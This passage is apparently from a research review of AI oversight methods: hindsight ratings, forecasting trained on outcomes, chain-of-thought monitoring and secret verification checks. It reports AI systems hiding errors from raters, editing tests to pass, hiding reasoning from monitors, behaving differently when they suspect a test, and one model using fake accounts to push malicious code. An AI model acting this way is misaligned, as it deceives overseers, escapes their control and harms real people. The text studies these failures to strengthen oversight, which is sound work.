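Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy, and then judged which store's service was more satisfying. In the hindsight condition, it was told whether its purchase had the required feature before making this judgment. Each assistant was trained on 10,000 of these comparisons. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B.

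| Ratings used in training | Customer satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while the true benefit fell.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with assistants based on Llama-3-8B. Each person rated the service, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product.

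| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differed, so a company that collected only those would have had no sign that one assistant was much worse.

These people tested finished assistants, while the training ratings came from the simulated customer. In a separate check, 30 people tried each of ten scenarios, and in every scenario the simulated customer preferred the same store as most of them.

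The simulated customer was about ten times the size of the assistants, so the experiment doesn't show a weak overseer supervising a stronger model. A weaker rater could probably have done the same job, though, since it takes little skill to notice that a television lacks a feature. Hindsight reduced the assistants' information advantage, but it didn't give the customer any facts that the assistants lacked, because they had the list of features all along.

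### How much hindsight is enough

Liang, Hu and colleagues also proved that ratings approach the ideal as raters see more of the consequences. They define the value of an interaction as the sum of all later rewards, discounted by γ for each step of delay. A rater who has seen N steps misses the rest. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, the missing part can change a comparison between two interactions by at most:

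m = γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

The proof assumes that raters make random mistakes, but fewer when the two interactions differ greatly in value. If interaction A is better than B by D, an ideal rater prefers A with probability σ(βD). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and β measures the rater's consistency. With N steps of hindsight, the probability lies between σ(β(D − m)) and σ(β(D + m)).

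For example, let γ be 0.9, let rewards range from 0 to 1, and let both β and D be 1. An ideal rater prefers A 73% of the time. With 50 steps of hindsight, m is less than 0.05, and a rater with that much hindsight prefers A between 72% and 74% of the time. With no hindsight, m is 9, and the guarantee allows the rater to prefer A almost any percentage of the time. If γ is 0.99, so that distant consequences matter more, the same precision takes about 760 steps.

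The theorem also assumes that the rater sees what really follows from the interaction. In the experiments, a model simulated it.

### When the outcome is simulated

Simulation avoids both the wait and the harm of letting real customers make bad purchases. A simulator can't add facts it didn't already have, but it helps because it works out the consequences without using the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by raising false hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator therefore gives the chatbot no reason to mislead. The last row of their training results supports this, since the less accurate simulator still produced a benefit.

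This argument covers errors that the conversation could influence, but not errors about the decision itself. If a simulator wrongly predicts that extended warranties always pay off, training will reward the assistant for selling them. The shopping task hardly tests for such errors, because whether a television has 8K is settled before anyone buys it. A simulator for medical or investment advice would have to predict much less certain outcomes.

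Hindsight can also be accurate but incomplete. In another example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight called a $950 model the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. After buying the $950 model, the customer would learn that it had adjustable racks, but not that the cheaper one did too.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

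*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) develops a theory of raters with incomplete information. The model sees the whole situation, but the human rater sees only part of it, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems best given that belief. RLHF then trains the model to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the rater.

Let G be the true value of what the model did and G_obs the value that the human infers. The human's two possible errors are:

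overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the policy with the highest true value, it looks better to the human and leads the human to overestimate its value more on average. It shows overjustification if, compared with that same policy, it leads the human to underestimate its value less but has a lower true value, so it sacrifices real value to prove how well it is doing. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

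They proved that if RLHF prefers a policy that isn't the best to the one that is, the preferred policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the human sees.

In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install a second program, CUDA, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also hide error messages, which the human dislikes, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5. The human reads only the log, and a log that shows only the driver installation could mean that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure.

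The table gives two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time, and a human who sees only the driver in the log suspects a hidden failure with probability 50%. In the second, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and the human suspects one with probability 90%.

| After installing the driver, the agent | Case 1: true value | Case 1: apparent value | Case 2: true value | Case 2: apparent value |
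|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, a hidden failure has a true value of 1 − 6 = −5. The human thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped, which is worth 1, and so estimates the value as the average, −2. An open failure is worth −4, so hiding the failure looks better to the human even though it is worse. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation.

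In the second case, the agent should stop, but the human is so suspicious of a short log that stopping appears to be worth −4.4. The agent therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. Greater suspicion prevents the first failure but causes this one, which is called overjustification.

Lang and colleagues then tried training that accounted for the human's beliefs, which they assumed were known exactly. The agent still hid errors in the first case. It chose correctly in the second, but they attribute that to luck. Accounting for a rater's beliefs doesn't supply the facts the rater is missing, but hindsight sometimes can, because a user who later tries to run CUDA will find that it isn't installed.

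### When the first evidence is an accident

Some consequences are too damaging to wait for before rating an action. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* models a warehouse where a robot and its operator each have private information. The robot has sensors that show whether a shelf is about to collapse, but the operator can't read them. Only the operator knows how she weighs safety against speed.

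The robot proposes to grab an item quickly from the shelf. This is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, so she values the proposal at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. If the robot asked, she would approve the proposal unless she took the question as a warning. The robot expects this, so it avoids the penalty for asking (100) by grabbing the item without her approval, and it brings down the stack.

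Each dangerous grasp has a 90% chance of causing an accident that couldn't happen with a sound shelf, so the operator will probably learn of the problem from the outcome of the first attempt, but only after the damage is done.

The two could avoid this by agreeing that the robot asks only when it has found a danger. The operator would then stop the robot whenever it asked, and her initial estimate of the risk wouldn't matter. In this example, asking is worthwhile if the robot thinks there is more than about a 12% chance (100/840) that she would want to stop it. But the game assumes that the robot and operator have the same goals, and a robot rewarded only for speed would have no reason to ask.

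### Recorded labels that experts couldn't supply

Reading an outcome can take far less skill than predicting it. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a model on retinal photographs from about 284,000 patients. Eye doctors can't reliably tell a patient's sex from such a photograph, but the patient's records include it. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the model could tell which was which about 97% of the time.

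The model also learned to predict serious heart and circulatory problems over the next five years. On the same measure, it picked out the patient who would have such a problem about 70% of the time. These labels could be assigned only after the patients' outcomes had been recorded.

The people who supplied these labels didn't need to know anything about retinas. Unlike the student models that Burns and colleagues trained on weak labels, a model trained on accurate records doesn't have to overcome its supervisors' mistakes. It can learn to detect things that no expert could have pointed out.

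### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Forecasts are harder to grade than answers about a patient's sex. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain may have been right even if the day stayed dry, so a scorer needs a rule that rewards good probabilities over many events.

The Brier score is the squared error of a forecast, the same measure as for an overseer's estimates, so lower is better. If a forecaster believes that the chance is q but reports p, the expected score again splits into two parts:

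q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's report affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Only an honest report therefore minimizes the expected score, and a rule with this property is called strictly proper. A forecaster whose belief is 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.30 from reporting 100%, and 0.25 from reporting 50%.

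Other rules can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), the forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest forecast, but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

The second term, q(1 − q), is lower on average for a forecaster who knows more. Suppose it rains on 70% of days, and one forecaster always says 70%. A better forecaster can tell which half of the days have a 90% chance of rain and which half have a 50% chance. The term averages 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.17 for the second. A scorer who knows nothing about weather can rank them just by checking whether it rained.

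Because of luck, the worse forecaster gets the better score on 30% of days, so it takes about 70 days to see clearly which forecaster is better. By then, the better forecaster's expected lead is twice its typical random variation.

### Forecasting models trained on resolved questions

Scoring forecasts after the outcome is known matters because few people can now forecast better than the best AI systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on standard questions. A less skilled person can still grade the AI's forecasts against what happened, and the grades can serve as rewards.

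*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative Brier score as its reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several scoring rules as rewards. On 965 new questions, every trained version had a better Brier score than the original model and gave probabilities that matched actual frequencies more closely.

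Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking a model to predict events that they already know about but that happened after the model's knowledge ends. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, used language models to turn news articles into about 50,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They gave the model being trained only news from at least a month before each question's resolution date.

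More than 40% of the questions selected from the articles contained the answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the model's forecasts worse. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered questions had a better Brier score on new questions than the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS.

The choice of reward also mattered. The model had to give an answer and the probability that the answer was right. Rewarding accuracy alone made its probabilities so poor that it would have scored better by always reporting zero confidence. Rewarding only a version of the Brier score led it to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

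That response is honest but unhelpful, and the scoring rule gives the model little reason to guess instead. An honest model with a chance c of being right scores c² on average, so a guess with a 5% chance scores only 0.0025. Adding a point for a correct answer raises this to 0.0525. The extra point doesn't depend on the model's reported probability, so the model still does best by reporting it honestly, whatever answer it gives. With this combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time.

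*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) also trained the model to look for evidence. The model searched a news archive and made forecasts at several dates before each event, each time using only articles published by that date. One outcome could then be used to grade several forecasts. Training on 1,028 resolved events improved the model's accuracy on new events from 41.6% to 50.5% and its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Using only one date per event gave a Brier score of 0.668. The questions often had more than two possible outcomes, and spreading probability evenly over the options scored 0.771.

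To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues gave several models the articles it had found before and after training. Each did slightly better, by 0.011 to 0.016, with the articles found after training. When the trained and untrained versions of the original model read the same articles, the trained version did better by about 0.06. Training therefore helped mostly by improving how the model turned evidence into probabilities, and only slightly by helping it find better evidence.

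GRPO normally subtracts the group's average reward and divides the result by how much the rewards in the group vary. This division can undo the scoring rule's reward for honesty. For forecasts near 70%, scores vary about 2.3 times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. The division therefore gives too little weight to cases where the event doesn't happen, so when the true chance is 70%, training pushes the forecast towards 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3/2.3), or about 84%. The distortion grows as forecasts rise. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the division made the model overconfident without significantly changing how often its top choice was right, and removing it improved the probabilities.

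Long training on outcomes may also cause overconfidence. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that it can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and suggests stopping training early.

### Delay, missing outcomes and luck

Using past events saves time, but a model may have seen the outcomes in its earlier training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) therefore recommends testing models on questions that were still unresolved during training. *FutureWorld* (2026) also avoids the problem in training, by using live questions and giving rewards as the real outcomes arrive. The model's forecasts generally improved over eight consecutive days of training. This works for questions that resolve within days, but the effects of a pension plan or a climate policy take too long to appear for a model to learn from them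 before someone has to decide whether to trust its advice.

Ratings given after the outcome is known come too late to prevent irreversible harm, though a bad rating after a disaster may improve the next model. Outcomes from smaller accidents or simulations can help if they resemble the disaster closely enough.

Some outcomes never become available. Alexander identifies conditional forecasts as an open challenge. For example, no one can check a forecast of how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash if that party loses. Advice has the same problem, because a customer sees the results of only one choice. Many other outcomes are observable, but nobody records them. A company may know whether a customer returned a television without knowing whether the customer was happy with it.

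Luck becomes a bigger problem as forecasters become closer in skill. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. Scores varied so much between questions that chance could easily explain this difference (p = 0.935). An overseer who sees only one outcome has much less evidence than a tournament provides. A reckless investment can make money while a careful one loses it, so judging a single decision requires evidence of how the model reached it.

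## Overseers who read an agent's logs and reasoning

The usual evidence of how an AI agent reached a decision is its log, which records the agent's actions and their results. For a coding agent, the actions include running commands and editing files, and the results include test reports and error messages. Many logs also contain the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before acting.

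Reading a log can take much less skill than doing the task. Suppose an agent can't fix a faulty program and instead changes the tests so that they always pass. An overseer who also couldn't fix the program can still notice that the agent edited the tests. If the agent wrote that changing the tests would be easier, the overseer can notice this without reading the code.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a weaker model monitor a stronger one for reward hacking. The weaker model caught more reward hacking when it could read the stronger model's reasoning than when it saw only the stronger model's actions.

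Developers now monitor their own agents this way. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking read the tool use and reasoning of OpenAI's internal agents after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. By October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system had several layers: probes that read the model's internal activity, then a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

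These monitors are often strong models themselves. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that one frontier agent is typically used to monitor another. The monitor's job is easier than the agent's, but the two may be equally capable.

### A small monitor in a used-car sale

*Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor much smaller than most of the models it watched. One model tried to sell a used car to another for $12,600. The seller had instructions to hide that the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace. The buyer could see only the mileage, the asking price and the car's market value of $10,990 to $12,540.

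After each of the seller's messages, a monitor with 2 billion parameters compared the message with the seller's reasoning. In one case, the seller reasoned that a shudder was "temporarily masked and not documented" but wrote in its message that the car ran perfectly. Detecting this conflict required no knowledge of cars. The monitor then warned the buyer.

A 27B buyer facing a 235B seller walked away from about 8% of sales without the monitor and 41% with it. When the researchers told the seller about the monitor, the figure rose to 56%, but the seller hid the defect about as often as before.

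The researchers checked 60 of the monitor's alerts by hand and found that 50 were correct. The monitor was right in 37 of 40 alerts about the two larger sellers, but in only 13 of 20 about a seller of its own size, whose confused writing sometimes looked like deception.

Coffey and colleagues did not measure how many deceptions the monitor missed. With the same 2B buyer, the monitor raised 179 alerts about the 2B seller and 108 about the 235B seller. The researchers suspect that the larger model hid its deception better, but false alarms could explain much of the difference. If the error rates from the hand check apply, roughly 116 of the 179 alerts and 97 of the 108 were correct.

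How much a warning helped also depended on the buyer's ability to act on it. The 2B buyer still accepted most of the 235B seller's deals. A fair price for the car, its market value minus the cost of the repair, was roughly $5,000 to $6,500, and many monitored sales closed well above that.

The experiment had no monitor that read only the seller's messages, so it can't show how much access to the reasoning helped. But the buyer's information didn't mention the defect, and a monitor without the reasoning would have had little basis for an alert.

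### How a log differs from an answer key

The supervised model writes its own chain of thought, whereas an answer key exists before the model acts and is outside its influence. Coffey and colleagues' monitor had no information about the car that the seller lacked, and if the seller had left the defect out of its reasoning, the monitor would have had nothing to report. Reading the reasoning therefore gives the overseer only information the model already has.

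The other parts of a log depend less on the model, because the agent chooses which commands to run but the server generates the replies. Even so, Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that overseers should treat everything an agent outputs as untrusted and protect the systems that record and display it as carefully as any other security-critical system.

Rein adds that current models are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. In one case at OpenAI, an agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

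Written reasoning is most useful to an overseer when it is readable and complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls these qualities legibility and coverage, with coverage meaning that the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. It distinguishes both from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. A model could write a clear and complete argument for an answer it chose for some other reason.

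Using the reasoning as a training signal can make it less informative. If training penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may stop writing about the plan but still cheat. Baker and colleagues warned about this, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes less direct ways this could happen. Even if a developer rewards only final answers for looking good, the reasoning may start to look good too, because the same weights produce both. If a developer repeatedly uses a monitor to find and fix flaws in training tasks, the reward hacking that remains will tend to be the kind that the monitor can't see in the reasoning.

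It is therefore safer to use written reasoning in a monitor that only raises alarms than to base a reward on it. A sound answer key doesn't have this problem, because training a model against the key doesn't change the key.

Training can also make reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. The method uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor looks for. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three.

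### Measuring what the reasoning reveals

To measure how much a monitor can learn from written reasoning, researchers need to know what influenced the model's answer. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, controlled one influence by adding a hint to some questions, which was the correct answer presented as the user's guess. A monitor then read the reasoning and decided whether the model had relied on the hint.

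A model would answer some of these questions correctly without the hint, so the monitor shouldn't flag every correct answer. The share of correct answers that the hint must have caused is at least:

R = (accuracy with hint − accuracy without hint) / accuracy with hint

The score is the share of correct answers that the monitor flagged, divided by R and capped at 1. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time without the hint and 80% with it. R is then 0.5, so the hint caused at least half of the correct answers. If the monitor flags 30% of the correct answers, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

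Wang and colleagues used this score to study looped models, which run their internal calculations through the same layers several times before writing each token. More loops let a model do more computation without writing more text. The researchers told the models not to mention the hint. When they increased the loops from the usual four to eight, a 1.4B model's score fell from 78% to 42% on logic questions and from 41% to 24% on science questions. It also fell on engineering questions, but stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks.

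The monitor had 27 billion parameters, many more than the models it was reading, so the drop in the score probably came from what those models wrote rather than from limits in the monitor. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no sign that looped models are harder to monitor in general.

### The decline of visible reasoning

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over what their reasoning revealed. This was reassuring because a model with little control over its reasoning can't easily keep a bad intention out of it.

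This had changed by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of this control, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, when the two models' reasoning was matched for length. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, Astra is also less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told both models to evade a monitor that read only their reasoning, the monitor caught far less of what Astra did than of what Sol did.

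Newer models can also do more without writing any reasoning. AISI tested this with maths problems that models had to answer without showing their working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and estimated the time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. Its authors had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

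A monitor can't read reasoning that isn't there, so even a more capable monitor can't fully make up for this loss.

The trend will be hard to reverse if it comes from the same changes that make models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing their reasoning down when they start from a base model with lower perplexity (one that predicts text more accurately). Some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

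OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, since a model that can hide its reasoning may not do so. It still concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence linking perplexity to monitorability and asks all frontier labs to publish how the two are related in their own models.

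AISI nevertheless considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. Models also still struggle to keep leaving something out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. Monitors that read reasoning may therefore keep catching complicated plans after short, simple misbehaviour has disappeared from the text.

### Models that suspect a test

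A test log is most informative if the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. AISI's results cast doubt on whether models do. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

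Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while it had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Investigators later used the records to work out what it had done, which included using fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

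Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they knew they were being tested. Logs alone may not settle the question. A mention of a test in a model's reasoning is evidence that it suspected one, but a model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

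### When part of the record is missing

Even an accurate log is of limited use to an overseer who sees only part of it. Agents' logs can be very long, so systems often shorten them before passing them to a model. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how shortening logs affects judges that check an agent's tool calls, such as a request to a car-hire service, before the calls run.

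In one example, an agent searched for cars at Perth Airport and then asked for details of one, using its ID number. The judges saw only the first 1,000 of the search result's 8,560 characters, and the ID appeared at character 2,946. The agent had copied the ID correctly, but all four judges rejected it.

Each of the seven judges tested had its threshold set so that it accepted 80% of correct values overall. On a set of multi-step tasks, the judges' acceptance rates for correct values were 56 to 81 percentage points lower when the shortened log had lost the source of those values. The gap was 77 points for a 4B judge and 57 points for a 27B judge from a later generation, so a larger judge did not solve the problem.

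When these judges lacked the source, they tended to favour whatever value they could see rather than being unsure. In a controlled test, the researchers moved the correct value past the point where the record was cut off and left a wrong one in view. The judges usually scored the wrong value higher. Three of the judges also did the test with the full record, and they almost always scored the correct value higher.

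Judges also tended to reject correct default values that the user hadn't mentioned, even though no information had been cut and the tool's description stated the default.

To address this, Ma and colleagues had another model read the full record and write down the value it expected and where that value came from. This model didn't see the value the agent had proposed. The judge then read this reference along with its usual shortened log. The table shows how often the 27B judge scored a correct value above an incorrect one on the multi-step tasks, where guessing would give 50%.

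| What the judge saw | Correct value ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Shortened record | 78.9% |
| Full record | 85.5% |
| Shortened record and a reference based on it | 85.5% |
| Shortened record and a reference that an 8B model based on the full record | 88.6% |
| Shortened record and a reference that a 27B model based on the full record | 95.1% |
| Full record and the same 27B model's reference | 96.0% |

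The full record and the written reference each helped the judge about equally on their own, and much more together. The judge needed both the missing information and help finding the relevant part. When it could reason before scoring, the judge reached 90.3% with the full record and no reference, still well below its score with the 27B model's reference.

The 8B model's result is the most encouraging for weak oversight. Its reference improved the judgement of a model more than three times its size, because it had read parts of the record that the larger model hadn't. Skill still mattered, though, since the 8B model did less well than the 27B model did with the same record.

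The judges relied on these references even when the references were wrong. On two of the three sets of tasks, the researchers replaced the correct value in a reference with an incorrect one, and the judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often. The model that writes the reference depends on the log, so a mistake or a deliberately misleading tool result in the log could lead the judge to approve a harmful action. Ma and colleagues recommend that a person, or a check that doesn't rely on the judge, still review any high-stakes call.

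## Secret checks that a stronger system cannot anticipate

An agent writes much of its own log, so a capable enough agent can influence what the overseer finds there. It has less influence over a check that the overseer chooses in secret. For some tasks, researchers have proved that such a check works no matter how capable the agent is.

### A coin toss that the prover can't see

The proofs come from the theory of interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a verifier with limited computing power questions the prover before accepting or rejecting the claim. The protocol must ensure that a prover with a true claim almost always succeeds and that a prover with a false claim almost always fails, whatever strategy it uses.

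A standard example uses graphs, which are networks of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same network with the dots labelled differently. Anyone can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by listing which dot matches which. It is harder to prove that two large graphs are not isomorphic, because a failure to find a match doesn't show that none exists. In 1991, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, published this solution:

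1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs, relabels its dots at random and sends the scrambled copy to the prover.
2. The prover says which graph the copy came from.
3. The verifier compares this answer with the coin toss.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the copy matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, the copy is equally likely to have come from either graph, so it reveals nothing about the coin toss. Even a prover with unlimited computing power is right only half the time, and it passes 20 rounds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

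The coin toss is privileged information that the verifier creates for itself. The verifier picks the answer first and builds the question from it, so it doesn't need to be able to solve the question, unlike someone writing an answer key for an existing exam. Scrambling a graph takes little computing power, but recognising the scrambled copy may take a lot. The prover can work out the result of the toss only if its claim is true.

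The protocol fails if the secret leaks, because a prover that can see the coin toss will pass every round with a false claim. Interactive proofs in general also need random choices. Goldreich and colleagues note that a verifier without them can only check a written proof.

### Replacing the secret with public randomness

In 1986, Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that the verifier's random choices don't have to be secret. They showed how to convert any interactive proof into one that uses public random choices, with at most two extra messages. The conversion has to change the protocol, because announcing the coin toss in the graph example would give away the answer.

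*On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (Arnon and Rothblum, 2021) explains how the conversion works for graphs. A graph with n dots and no symmetries has n! differently labelled copies. Two such graphs have 2 × n! copies between them if they are different, but only n! if they are isomorphic, because they then share the same copies. With six dots, the totals are 1,440 and 720. To show that the graphs are different, the prover only has to show that the set of copies has the larger size.

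The verifier publicly picks a random rule that assigns every possible graph to a numbered box, and then picks a random box. The prover has to find a scrambled copy of either original graph in that box and show how it was scrambled. With 4,096 boxes, the prover can do this at least 29% of the time if the six-dot graphs are not isomorphic, but at most 18% if they are. The verifier can tell the two cases apart by repeating the test and counting the successes.

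The prover can see which box it has to search, but it can't predict the box in advance. This kind of public randomness is enough for a verifier to check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take the verifier far too long.

The conversion makes the honest prover's job much harder. In the original protocol, the prover only had to recognise a graph, but now it has to search for one in a particular box. Arnon and Rothblum say that a straightforward version takes the prover exponential time. They also show that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, any general-purpose conversion that treats the original protocol as a black box causes a large slowdown. The classical theory gives the prover unlimited time, but real AI systems have limited time, so a secret can still be useful in practice.

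### Checking a quantum computer with an ordinary one

An ordinary computer can easily check some results from a quantum computer, such as the factors of a large number, which it can multiply together. Many other results can't be checked so easily. In 2004, Daniel Gottesman asked whether an ordinary computer could check them all. Early solutions either gave the verifier a small quantum computer or required two quantum provers that couldn't communicate. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) showed how an ordinary computer can check a single quantum computer.

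The verifier first turns its question into one about the energy of a set of qubits, the quantum version of bits. If the answer is yes, the qubits can be in a state with low energy. If the answer is no, every possible state has high energy. Estimating the energy takes only two kinds of measurement, called standard and Hadamard. The verifier can't measure qubits, so the prover must do it, and the protocol has to stop the prover from making up the results. It uses four messages:

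1. The verifier secretly chooses a kind of measurement for each qubit. It sends the prover a function for each one and keeps a secret key that can reverse the function. For a standard measurement, each output of the function comes from one input. For a Hadamard measurement, each output comes from two inputs. The prover can't tell which type of function it has.
2. The prover prepares the qubits, applies the functions and sends back the outputs, which commit it to a particular quantum state.
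3. The verifier randomly asks for either a test or a measurement.
4. In a test, the prover must supply an input that produces each output. In a measurement, it makes a Hadamard measurement of everything and reports the results, which the verifier decodes with the secret keys.

For qubits with a standard measurement, the verifier ignores the prover's final report and uses the key to read the result from the second message. For the others, the verifier calculates the result m as:

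m = b ⊕ d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁)

Here b and d are the prover's reported measurements, x₀ and x₁ are the two inputs that produce the output the prover sent earlier, and ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ. The second part of the formula determines whether the verifier flips b. The prover can find one of the two inputs but not both, so it can't predict whether the verifier will flip b or choose the result.

Mahadev also proved a limit on what a prover can gain by sometimes failing the checks. If it fails with probability p, its results can differ by up to about √p from those of a prover that always passes. A failure rate of 1% allows a difference of about 10%, so the verifier can't ignore even rare failures.

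Unlike the graph protocol, this one fails against a prover with unlimited computing power, which could find both inputs. *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) explains that the protocol relies on the learning-with-errors problem being hard for quantum computers. This problem involves recovering a list of secret numbers from many equations that each contain a small error.

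AI has recently weakened a related assumption. In November 2026, Anthropic released a new quantum attack on some versions of the problem that have extra algebraic structure. An internal version of Claude found the attack, according to Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Mahadev's construction uses the version without this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on systems without the structure and that some of its other results strengthen the case for those systems. Mahadev's assumption therefore still looks sound, but an overseer that relies on cryptography has to consider whether the system it supervises could break it.

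### Planted tasks with known answers

Most AI work has no mathematical protocol, but an overseer can still mix tasks with known answers into a system's ordinary work. As in the graph protocol, the overseer can often start from the answer, for example by putting a fault into a working program and asking the system to find it. It can also use old tasks whose outcomes are now known, or pay experts to solve a few tasks carefully.

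Suppose a system corrupts a random 5% of its work and can't tell which tasks the overseer planted. Each planted task then has a 95% chance of missing the corruption. The chance that 100 planted tasks all miss it is:

0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.006, or 0.6%

Now suppose that the system recognises nine in ten planted tasks and does those honestly. A planted task catches the system only if the system fails to recognise it (probability 0.1) and also corrupts it (probability 0.05). The chance of both is 0.005, so each planted task misses with probability 0.995. For 100 tasks, the chance is:

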